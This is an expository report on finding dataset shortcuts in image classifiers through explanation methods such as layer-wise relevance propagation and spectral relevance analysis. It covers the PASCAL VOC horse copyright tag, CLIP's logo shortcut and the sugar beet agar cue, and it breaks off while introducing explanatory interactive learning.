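# Finding unknown shortcuts in datasets through model explanations and human feedback

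## Dataset shortcuts and the tools used to look for them

A dataset shortcut is a cue that predicts the labels in a dataset and that a trained model uses, even though the cue is not what the task is about. To train an image classifier, a developer supplies pictures labelled with the right answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights until its outputs match. This procedure does not favour the evidence an expert would use over any other pattern that yields the same answers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) groups many of the resulting failures under one name. One is a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then make a fair guess at the diagnosis from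 that hospital's pneumonia rate.

Once developers know of such a cue, they can remove it or train the model not to rely on it. Finding an unknown cue is harder. People inspect explanations of the model's decisions, test the cues they suspect, correct the model and inspect it again.

### Why a held-out test set misses the shortcut

Suppose a developer collects chest X-rays from two hospitals to train a pneumonia detector. Hospital A takes the sicker patients, and its scanner prints a letter P in the corner of every film, while Hospital B's scanner prints nothing. The hospital is a confounder, a property of the data that varies with the label and so offers the model a shortcut. The letter reveals which hospital took the X-ray, and it becomes a shortcut once the model's answers depend on it.

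The developer sets aside 200 films at random for testing. One imaginary model, the letter model, predicts pneumonia whenever it detects a P. Another, the lung model, uses the lung tissue and is right nine times in ten, regardless of what appears in the corner of the film.

| | Letter P printed | No letter |
|---|---|---|
| **Pneumonia** | 90 films: letter model 90 right, lung model 81 right | 10 films: letter model 0 right, lung model 9 right |
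| **No pneumonia** | 10 films: letter model 0 right, lung model 9 right | 90 films: letter model 90 right, lung model 81 right |

Both models classify 180 films correctly, so both score 90%. Because the split was random, the test data has the same imbalance as the training data, and average accuracy does not reveal the difference between the models. At a third hospital, where half the films carry a P regardless of diagnosis, the letter model would drop to 50% and the lung model would stay at 90%.

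Geirhos and colleagues produced the same effect with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at top right or bottom left and the moons at top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with that layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer depended on shape. It could have passed the original test using shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Six years later, models are still tested on data from the same source as their training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) notes that validation and test splits often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data, so average accuracy overstates how well a model will do elsewhere.

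The four cells of the table do reveal the letter model's failure, since it gets every film wrong in two of them. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the combination of label and cue where it does worst. It is 0% for the letter model and 90% for the lung model. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured it on Waterbirds, a dataset they built by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. However, worst-group accuracy can be computed only if someone has already recorded the background of every picture.

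### Competing names

Several research communities have studied this problem under different names. Steinmann and colleagues (2024) define the terms as follows in their survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. A spurious correlation is a correlation in the data between the label and a feature irrelevant to the task. A shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. "Clever Hans behaviour" means the same as a shortcut and is named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the faces of the people who asked them. Strictly speaking, a confounder is a common cause that makes two things occur together, though many machine-learning papers use the word for the misleading feature.

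The definitions also differ in substance. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye et al., 2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that is non-predictive of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a cue can go with the label in every image and still be spurious. That objection seems right, since a letter printed on all the pneumonia films and no others would be an especially easy shortcut for a model to learn. From here on, this report uses the word "shortcut" and keeps "confounder" in its broad sense of a property, such as hospital or patient age, that varies with the label.

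### Present, used, illegitimate

Discussions of shortcuts often conflate three questions: whether the data contains a cue, whether the model uses it, and whether using it is illegitimate for the task.

If the hospital recorded which films carry a P, a table of counts like the one above is enough to show whether the cue is in the data. Some such correlations exist in the world, as waterbirds do spend more time near water. Others come from how the sample was collected, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. A larger dataset does not fix either problem, and Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

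It is harder to show that a model uses information than that it encodes it, because some of what a model encodes may have no effect on its answers. Researchers can often predict a patient's sex or age from the internal activations of a chest X-ray model, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, pointed out that it remained unclear how to show whether a model uses such information. Later that year, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, proposed testing this by changing how strongly a model encodes the information. They trained 125 versions of a model that detects fluid around the lungs, pushing each to encode the patient's age more or less strongly, and checked whether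 fairness across ages changed as a result. In the original data, versions that encoded age less strongly were slightly fairer. When the researchers widened the age gap between patients with and without fluid to about 11 years, the link became strong (a rank correlation of −0.67 between error in predicting age and unfairness, compared with −0.22 in the original data). The link disappeared when they balanced the ages of the two groups.

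A more recent study, *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), separates even more sharply whether a model encodes an attribute from whether it uses it. The study covered 230,697 X-rays, 24 patient attributes and six pretrained models. For each attribute, the researchers measured how well a simple classifier could recover it from the model's summary of the image, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then subtracted the part of the summary that the attribute could linearly predict, retrained the disease classifier and recorded how far its score fell. Sex was recoverable at 0.942, but subtracting it lowered the disease classifier's score by less than 0.001. Heart failure was recoverable at only 0.774, but subtracting it caused the largest fall, 0.018. The best predictor of these falls was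 how strongly an attribute was associated with a disease in the hospital's records, which accounted for about half the variation. Counting how often attributes and diseases occur together is therefore a sensible way to decide where to look first, though it cannot prove use. The result covers linear use only. A small nonlinear network could still recover sex at 0.97 after the subtraction, and the researchers describe their measure as one of association, not cause.

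Whether a cue is illegitimate depends on what people want from the model. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if the task were to recognise a bird's habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. In medicine, age is hard to classify as legitimate or illegitimate because many diseases become more or less likely with age. Brown and colleagues therefore reserve "shortcut" for an effect that makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. In the data for their skin-disease model, acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the rest. The model encoded age strongly and was much less sensitive to acne in older people. Yet changing how much age it encoded had no systematic effect on fairness, so the unfairness apparently had another cause.

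Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, read 287 papers to see why researchers call a correlation spurious. About 44% of the papers cited failure on new data, 36% cited irrelevance, 28% cited harm, and 18% cited the fact that a human would not use the cue; some papers gave more than one reason. Only 4% used a causal definition. A letter on an X-ray is spurious by almost any of these criteria. Patient age may be spurious by one and not by another, in which case someone responsible for the task has to decide whether it counts.

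### Four families of explanation

**Heatmaps** mark how much each part of an input counted towards the model's output. A simple recipe, gradient times input, multiplies each input value by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as that value changes. Take a pneumonia model with just three inputs, each between 0 and 1: haze in the lungs, sharpness of the diaphragm's edge, and brightness of the corner where the letter sits. Its score is 3 × haze − 1 × edge + 2 × letter, and a score above 1 means pneumonia. For a film with slight haze and a bright letter the sum runs:

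| Input | Value | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Edge | 0.4 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Letter | 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| **Score** | | | **2.2** |

The gradient alone would rank haze first, but the product ranks the letter first because it measures what produced this particular score. Blanking out the corner lowers the score by exactly 2.0, which is the letter's contribution. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proved that on a linear model, several popular heatmap methods give the same result as each other and as blanking out inputs one at a time. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) extends this to any method that meets a short list of axioms.

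The methods give different results on deep networks, which are not linear. A single number per pixel cannot show how pixels affect the output in combination. Heatmaps can also miss a shortcut, even in the toy model. On a film without a letter, the third product is zero, so the heatmap shows no sign of the shortcut, although the model still has the weight of 2. A clean heatmap for one image is therefore little evidence that the model will not use a shortcut on another.

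**Concept vectors** explain a classifier's behaviour through concepts people can name, rather than through pixels. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for computing them. To test whether stripes matter to a "zebra" classifier, a user collects some pictures of striped things and some random pictures, records the network's activations at one layer for both sets, and fits a flat boundary between them. The concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to that boundary. If h is the part of the network after that layer and a is the activations for a given zebra picture, the product ∇h(a) · v is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations move towards "striped". The share of zebra pictures for which this rate is positive summarises the whole class. Any set of pictures yields some vector, even a meaningless one,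 so the researchers refit the vector against many random sets, typically 500 times, and keep only concepts with stable results.

If most pictures with the letter also show pneumonia, a vector fitted on all the pictures will point partly towards pneumonia. To avoid this, Delzer and Bender take the pictures with and without the suspected shortcut from the same class.

**Influential training examples** are the ones that most affected a particular prediction. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a prediction would change if one training image had been missing. Retraining the model once per image would take far too long, so they estimate the change. In the version that *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies to text, the influence score is g(test) · H⁻¹ g(train). Each g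 is the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase the model's error on that example, and H describes how the average training error curves around the current weights. A positive score means that the model would be less confident in its prediction without the training example. If a healthy patient is misdiagnosed with pneumonia and the most influential X-rays all have a P on them, the letter is a likely shortcut, but a person still has to notice the pattern. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, narrow the search by identifying influential regions within the training images. They report that this revealed shortcuts based on small patches that conventional heatmaps did not show.

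**Counterfactual images** show the input altered just enough to change the model's answer, and the viewer compares the two versions. In the three-input model, clearing the lungs completely lowers the score only to 1.6, which the model still classes as pneumonia, whereas erasing the letter lowers it to 0.2. If only one input may change, the counterfactual must fade the letter, which reveals the shortcut. But the result depends heavily on how the size of the change is measured. Under ordinary straight-line distance, the smallest change that lowers the score to the threshold alters all three inputs. The haze vanishes, the edge sharpens a little and the letter fades only from 1 to 0.76. A viewer would see the lungs clear and might well conclude that the model was working properly.

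### From a suspicion to a corrected model

An intervention test checks a suspicion raised by an explanation by adding, removing or swapping the suspected cue and measuring whether the output changes. To test the letter P, one would print it on healthy films and erase it from diseased ones. The edit itself can also change the output for reasons unrelated to the cue. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the size of the squares changed which regions seemed important. A sensible control is to make an edit of the same size in a region that should not matter to the prediction.

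Developers can correct a shortcut by changing the data, for example by cropping the corner off every film or adding films on which the letter and the diagnosis don't match. They can also correct it through the model's explanations. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, trace this idea to EluciDebug, a program that sorted email and displayed the words behind each decision. Users who saw it relying on an irrelevant word could reduce that word's weight directly, and continue until they were satisfied with the results. An image network has no single weight for "letter in the corner" that a user could reduce in this way. In explanatory interactive learning, the counterpart for larger models, the model shows its prediction with an explanation, a person corrects either one, and the model trains further on the correction. The correction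 is often a feedback mask, which marks the parts of the image that the model should or should not use. Training can then penalise explanations that conflict with the mask.

The inspection then starts again, because a model that can no longer use the letter may rely on another trace of the hospital, such as the film's exposure or the shape of its border. The first round of heatmaps may not have shown that trace.

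### Known and unknown shortcuts

Nearly every tool above works better for a known shortcut, meaning one that somebody has identified before the inspection begins. Researchers can then label the images, fill in the two-by-two table, compute worst-group accuracy, fit a concept vector and run an intervention test. Knowing the shortcut also makes it easier to correct. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to minimise the error of the worst group instead of the average error, and by stopping training early they reached 86.0% on the worst group of Waterbirds in 2019. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 91.4% for the same method and 86.7% for Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to images that a first model got wrong and needs background labels only for the validation images. Even with known shortcuts, Delzer and Bender found that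 choosing between corrected models became unreliable when the validation set contained very few counterexamples.

An unknown shortcut is one that the person inspecting the model has not been told about and has no label for, so they cannot collect example images of it. They can instead look through explanations without knowing what to look for, which, according to Delzer and Bender, means going through many heatmaps because not every image contains the cue. They can also search for slices, which are subsets of the data on which the model does badly, and try to work out what the members of each slice have in common. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes slice discovery as mainly useful for datasets whose attributes are unknown, whereas its own audit starts from sensitive attributes that are already known.

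Some recent methods try to work without labels for the cue. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) breaks a model's activations on Waterbirds into ten recurring components per class, each an unnamed concept vector. For misclassified images, it nudges the activations toward the correct answer and records which components switch on or off. The reasoning is that an image of a waterbird the model missed probably lacks water, so the nudge should switch the "water" component on. Suppressing the top-ranked components raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by up to 17.9 points. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which blond hair is correlated with gender, the gain was at most 10.4 points, and the components matched the gender labels only weakly.

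The method needs mistakes to work from, and there would be few informative ones if a cue agreed with the label in every available image. The researchers had to choose benchmarks whose shortcuts they already knew so that they could score the result. On a new dataset, someone would still have to look at the patches behind each flagged component and say what they show.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) proposes finding shortcuts without human annotation, by mapping how concepts inside an image model connect to one another. The method flags features that the model relies on but that rarely accompany the class in an unbiased environment. Deciding what counts as unbiased still requires human judgement, however. Steinmann and colleagues expected people to keep making the final decision for much the same reason, and saw people's time as the main constraint, since few are willing to check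 large numbers of images. A method from 2019 saves time by having a computer group similar heatmaps, so that a person looks at only a few from each group.

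## Horse photographs with a copyright tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), a method for grouping heatmaps, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). The paper also describes a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. The photographs came from PASCAL VOC, a public collection that researchers used for years to compare image-recognition systems. Its 2007 edition has 9,963 photographs in 20 classes, such as horse, boat and aeroplane.

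The researchers compared a deep neural network with a model that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the textures in different parts of a picture. The two seemed equally good at recognising horses. Average precision, a score that reaches 100 when a model ranks every horse photograph above all the others, was 80.45 for the Fisher vector model and 81.60 for the network. Over all 20 classes, the Fisher vector model scored 59.99 and the network 72.12, so horses looked like one of the older model's strengths.

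The network's heatmaps were brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's were often brightest on a small copyright tag in the lower left corner. The researchers then found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse images, in both the training and test sets. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace the tags to Flickr, where an automatic crawl collected the dataset's photographs and where horse pictures often carried a watermark. Neither the organisers of the PASCAL VOC competition nor its entrants noticed the tags for many years, though they were in plain view. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that anyone checking the photographs would have been looking at the animals.

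### Removing the tag and adding it

The researchers then erased the tag from a horse photograph that the Fisher vector model had classified correctly, and the model no longer recognised a horse. The bright spot vanished from the heatmap, while the rest stayed the same. The network's score hardly changed. They also pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector model had correctly found no horse in the original picture, but it found one after they added the tag.

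The published edits are only a handful of examples, but a comparison across the test set is consistent with them. The Fisher vector model recognised a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the network's recognition rate differed little between the two groups. This comparison is weaker evidence than the edits because the tagged photographs came from one horse-themed website and may have shared other features.

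A tag on a fifth of the images cannot by itself account for a score of 80, so the model must also have recognised horses in other ways. It probably used the tag partly because of its design. It divides each picture into overlapping areas, including the four quadrants, and computes a separate set of numbers for each, so it can easily give weight to a pattern in the lower left. The network, by contrast, had already trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection that includes zebras and sorrel horses. The two models also trained on different editions of PASCAL VOC, so the comparison can't show which of these differences protected the network.

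### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method starts from the model's output score and passes it backwards through the layers, dividing it up at each step, until every pixel has a share. The shares, called relevances, must add up to the score:

Σₚ Rₚ = f(x)

Here f(x) is the score for image x and Rₚ is the relevance of pixel p. This is the conservation rule, and it also applies at each neuron on the way down, where whatever relevance a neuron receives from above it passes on in full to the neurons below. The basic formula divides it in proportion to what each lower neuron contributed:

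Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

The term zᵢⱼ is the contribution of lower neuron i to upper neuron j, normally i's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. The fraction is therefore i's share of the total input to j.

Take a tiny horse detector with two inputs, the horse's outline and the tag, both present at strength 1. They feed two neurons. Neuron A weights the outline by 3 and the tag by 1, which gives it an activation of 4. Neuron B weights the outline by 1 and the tag by 4, which gives it 5. The output is 0.5 × A + 2 × B = 2 + 10 = 12. Going backwards, A receives a relevance of 2 and B receives 10, and each divides its amount between the two inputs:

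| | From A (relevance 2) | From B (relevance 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outline** | 3/4 × 2 = 1.5 | 1/5 × 10 = 2 | 3.5 |
| **Tag** | 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 | 4/5 × 10 = 8 | 8.5 |
| **Sum** | 2 | 10 | 12 |

The tag accounts for 8.5 of the 12 points, so it would be the bright spot on the heatmap. Gradient times input would give the same totals in this example, but in practice researchers use variants of the formula that give different results. For the network, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a variant that treats positive and negative contributions separately. For the Fisher vector model, they used a rule that spreads relevance evenly over each patch of pixels, which makes its heatmaps much coarser. Some of the visible difference between the two models' heatmaps therefore comes from the choice of rule, though the edits to the photographs do not depend on that choice.

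### Spectral relevance analysis, step by step

The researchers had found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps. With SpRAy, a computer sorts the heatmaps and ignores the photographs themselves.

The researchers first computed a heatmap for every test photograph in a class. They then shrank each heatmap to a grid of 20 × 20 cells by adding up the relevance inside each cell. Because of the conservation rule, a cell's total is still that region's share of the score. The researchers got much the same results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.

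The third step builds a similarity graph. The computer links each heatmap to its k most similar heatmaps, where k is the logarithm of the number of images. It records the links in a table W, where wᵢⱼ is 1 if either heatmap is among the other's k nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise.

The fourth step forms the graph Laplacian, L = D − W, where D is a table with each heatmap's number of links on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. To see why this helps, assign a number xᵢ to every heatmap and compute

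xᵀLx = Σ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², summed over all pairs.

The result is zero only if linked heatmaps always have equal numbers. When the graph falls into separate groups, each group can have its own number and the result is still zero. For this reason L has exactly one eigenvalue of zero for each separate group. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged.)

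Suppose there are four heatmaps, with the first linked to the second and the third to the fourth. The rows of L are (1, −1, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, −1) and (0, 0, −1, 1). Its eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros correspond to the two groups. If a weak link, of weight 0.1, is added between the second and third heatmaps, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. There is now a single connected group, but the large jump still comes after the second eigenvalue. Real heatmaps rarely fall into completely separate groups, so the fifth step is to read the number of clusters from this jump, called the eigengap, instead of counting exact zeros. For the PASCAL VOC runs, the researchers used a normalised version of L that lets them compare classes of different sizes.

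For the Fisher vector model's horse heatmaps, gaps appeared after the third and fourth eigenvalues, and the computer sorted the heatmaps into four clusters. For the network's heatmaps, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single cluster. The same was true of the raw photographs, so clustering them would not have isolated the tag.

In the last step, a person looks at each cluster. One contained heatmaps centred on a horse and rider, and another had heatmaps centred on wooden hurdles and other features of riding competitions. The heatmaps in the remaining two centred on the copyright tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

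Only the sorting in SpRAy is automatic, although Lapuschkin and colleagues write that it produces this summary "without any human interaction". The algorithm returns unnamed groups of similar heatmaps. A person has to recognise that two of them concern the same tag, decide whether a hurdle is a fair clue to a horse, and devise an edit to test a suspected shortcut. A person also chooses which classes to inspect. The algorithm helps by ranking the classes by their second eigenvalue, since a low value suggests separate groups. For the Fisher vector model, horses ranked first and boats second. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), including Lapuschkin, concede that the original procedure still involves considerable manual analysis, especially on datasets with many classes.

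The researchers already knew about the tag when they ran SpRAy on the horse photographs, so that run shows that the method can recover a known shortcut. SpRAy found an unknown shortcut in the aeroplane photographs, used by the network that had seemed sound on horses.

### Padded borders, water and sky

The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had shrunk the photographs and filled the missing strips by repeating the pixels at the edges. For a plane in flight, this usually adds bands of plain blue. The team had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing a problem with these bands. In the SpRAy results, the aeroplane class had unusually large gaps between its smallest eigenvalues, and one small cluster contained heatmaps that were bright along the top and bottom borders.

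To test the suspicion, the researchers filled the strips in other ways or cropped the photographs to a square. Each alternative lowered the average aeroplane score, random noise most of all. A uniform sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random uniform colour did. On photographs without an aeroplane, adding plain bands of a fitting colour raised the aeroplane score. The effect was larger for the roughly 3,800 wide photographs, which gain bands at the top and bottom, than for the roughly 900 upright ones, which gain them at the sides. The researchers' explanation is that a camera pointed at the sky leaves out rooftops and other objects near the ground.

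The researchers' own preprocessing created this shortcut, so nobody could have found it by inspecting the original photographs. A simple summary of the heatmaps also missed it. For each class, the team compared the average relevance outside the box drawn around the object with the average inside it. By this measure, the network relied little on context to recognise aeroplanes, because the border was only a secondary cue and averaging hid it.

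The Fisher vector model depended much more on context. It recognised boats mainly by the water in the lower part of the image, and the boats themselves often lowered the score because they covered the water. It classified a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane. It recognised aeroplanes partly by clear sky in the upper part of the image, and anything that interrupted the sky lowered the score. These cues are easier to defend than a copyright tag, since boats do float on water, but they fail for a boat in dry dock.

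The two models had similar scores on horses, boats and aeroplanes, so comparing scores would not have led anyone to these classes. The classes with the largest differences included birds, dogs and sheep. Comparing photographs with and without a suspected cue can also mislead. Both models did better on horses photographed with hurdles, but according to the heatmaps, only the Fisher vector model used the hurdles. The network used the riders' knees and the horses themselves, which were often photographed head-on in mid-jump.

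### Shortcuts that clustering can miss

The copyright tag was easy for SpRAy to find because it was common, compact and nearly always in the same place. The method compares heatmaps cell by cell, so if the tag had appeared in a random place on each photograph, two heatmaps with the tag in different corners would have been no more alike than two that highlighted unrelated objects. This happened to a mild degree in the horse results, where SpRAy split a single cue into two clusters according to the shape of the photograph.

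A cue that covers the whole image, such as a colour cast, may spread its relevance too thinly across the heatmap to form a recognisable patch. Even if the heatmaps formed a cluster, a person would see which pixels were relevant but not which property of those pixels mattered. The Fisher vector model's use of open sky is a partial example, because the researchers could see it in a two-dimensional plot of the heatmaps but it was less apparent in the eigenvalues. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) adds that heatmap methods can miss a model's sensitivity to shifting, rescaling or colour, and cannot highlight the absence of a feature.

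Rare cues can disappear when the computer builds the graph. With 300 images and the natural logarithm, k is about 6. If only three heatmaps share a cue, each has at most two neighbours that share it, and at least four from the rest of the class. The three are then linked to the main group and are unlikely to form their own cluster. A smaller k would help but would also break the larger groups into meaningless fragments.

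To partly address some of these problems, Delzer and Bender recommend computing relevance at a deeper layer of the network, where concepts that overlap in the picture tend to occupy separate channels. The computer can then cluster images by cues that a person could not tell apart on an ordinary heatmap. In their 2026 tests, however, SpRAy still struggled with complex features and very small groups.

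### Models trained without labels

Both PASCAL VOC classifiers learned from labelled photographs. Many newer systems begin with a foundation model, which learns general-purpose summaries of images from a large collection without labels for any particular task. Developers then train small classifiers on those summaries, and any shortcut in the summaries can pass to every classifier that uses them.

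Anomaly detectors learn what is ordinary and flag anything else. They provided early evidence that shortcuts do not depend on class labels. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) adapted the horse experiment by treating ImageNet photographs as ordinary and PASCAL VOC horses as anomalies. Their detector's heatmaps highlighted the copyright tag, along with bars and fences. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found that every detector it examined used shortcuts in at least some cases.

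Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues extended the search for shortcuts to foundation models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, a 2024 preprint that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. The preprint presents its results as the first of their kind, which is more accurate for the foundation models than for the anomaly detectors.

Their method, BiLRP, adapts LRP to a model that has no class score to explain. A foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers. Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products measures how similar the images are. BiLRP runs LRP on each entry for both images and multiplies the results, which divides the similarity among pairs of regions, one from each image. A person can then see which parts of the two images account for their similarity in the model.

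The researchers applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a model trained on radiology images and their captions. They had used PubMedCLIP to build a COVID-19 classifier from two collections of X-rays, only one of which contained COVID-19 patients. In the preprint, the classifier reached 88.6% accuracy with both classes weighted equally. It was right on every test image from the collection without COVID-19, but it wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 COVID-negative images (40%) from the other collection. BiLRP traced the similarity between pairs of COVID-positive X-rays to text printed on both. The researchers attribute the classifier's errors to this text, which is plausible, but the sample is small and the two collections probably differed in other ways.

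The evidence from ordinary photographs is firmer, because it includes an intervention test. BiLRP indicated that CLIP, a general model trained to match images with text, judged two garbage trucks similar partly because of a logo in the lower left corner. It also indicated that CLIP and two other models trained without labels, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the people in photographs of fish and hardly at all to the fish. The researchers trained classifiers on each model to tell apart eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish. They then inserted the logo into every truck picture, and tested the fish classifiers only on photographs with people in them, with the classes rebalanced. The preprint gives these accuracies, in per cent:

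| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| CLIP without text features | 85.2 | 85.0 | – | – |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

Only CLIP lost much accuracy to the logo. Removing the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text eliminated nearly all of the loss. The fish results are harder to interpret because they compare different sets of photographs. The model trained with labels also lost 2 points, so part of each drop may occur only because the photographs with people are harder to classify. Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points, which is more than that difference in difficulty can explain.

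Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to the training methods than to the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with text, and writing inside a picture helps with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle of the frame is often enough to match them by. If this explanation is right, collecting more photographs of the same kind would not remove the problem.

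The study also examines a kind of cue that ordinary heatmaps show poorly. A simple detector of manufacturing defects seemed to work well. Its heatmaps were brightest on the defects, but they also showed some unexplained relevance scattered over the background. The researchers split the relevance by spatial frequency, which separates fine grain from broad shapes, and found that the background relevance came mostly from fine grain. To test the effect of this grain, they switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths it away. The share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, and its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. After they added a blurring step at the input, the F1 score was 0.94 with the old shrinking method and 0.93 with the new one.

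## Sugar beet leaves and training on corrected explanations

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the copyright tag but did not train a horse classifier to ignore it. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues did train a network to ignore its shortcut. The network detected plant disease and had learned to use the gel under the leaves. The team included plant scientists, who could identify what the network should not use.

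The disease was Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal infection that does more damage to sugar beet than any other leaf disease. The researchers sprayed some plants with fungal spores and left others untreated. They stamped discs two centimetres wide out of the leaves and laid them on agar, a nutrient gel. Each day for five days, they photographed every disc with a hyperspectral camera, which recorded brightness at many wavelengths from violet to near infrared. The dataset had 2,410 images, 504 of them of healthy leaves. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

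The team put all the images of each disc in either the training set or the test set, so that the network could not score well by memorising individual leaves. The network reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 99% on the test images. A second network, which received only the three wavelengths of an ordinary colour photograph, reached about 88%.

### The gel under the leaves

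Such a high score on a difficult task made the team suspicious. They computed heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses a network's last convolutional layer. Each feature in that layer has a coarse grid of values covering the image. For each feature, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over the grid and multiplies the grid by that average. It then adds the weighted grids together and keeps the positive values.

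After noticing different patterns in individual heatmaps, the researchers used a version of SpRAy to sort the whole test set. The hyperspectral network's heatmaps fell into two groups. Those for healthy leaves covered large areas of the leaf, while those for infected leaves were brightest on the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The team then measured the light reflected by the agar itself and found that it differed between healthy and infected samples. This measurement identified the cue, which the heatmaps had only located. Sugar beets in a field do not grow on agar, so the 99% score is weak evidence of how well the network would work there.

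After examining the predictions and heatmaps, a plant physiologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a diagnosis, so the feedback mask for each image covered everything except the leaf. She did not mark which parts of the leaf the network should use, and for an early infection even an expert could not be sure of them. Schramowski and colleagues describe the interaction as simulated because she made one decision for all the images instead of correcting the network on each one.

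The researchers retrained both networks with a penalty for using the masked area. They also tested the hyperspectral network on images in which they had replaced the background with a uniform filling:

| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, filled with the average of the non-leaf areas | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, filled with the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |
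| Colour, original background | 88–89% | 87% |

On the original images, the correction lowered the hyperspectral network's score by four points, since the network could no longer benefit from the agar. With the agar hidden, the corrected network did better than the uncorrected one, which scored 81% with one filling in place of the agar and 50%, no better than guessing, with the other. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of filling.

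After the correction, the heatmaps lay entirely on the leaf and often highlighted the disease spots. But the network still lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed, so it was not ignoring the background completely, possibly because each cell in the last layer depends on a wide patch of the image. A cell over the leaf can therefore still carry information about the gel beside it.

The researchers could not make the colour network ignore the background entirely, even with penalties of very different strengths. They attribute this to a lack of other useful information in the colour images, because the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on light outside the visible range. They also trained a network on five classes of PASCAL VOC photographs, and it learned to use the horse tag. Penalising the tag's location removed it from the heatmaps but reduced accuracy from 78% to 73%.

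### CAIPI and its counterexamples

The training loop came from an earlier paper, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018), which introduced explanatory interactive learning. The method extends active learning, in which a model chooses the examples that a person labels. The model starts with a few labelled examples and a large unlabelled pool. In each round it picks an example, usually one it is uncertain about, and the person checks its prediction and the explanation for it. The rounds continue until the model is good enough or the budget runs out.

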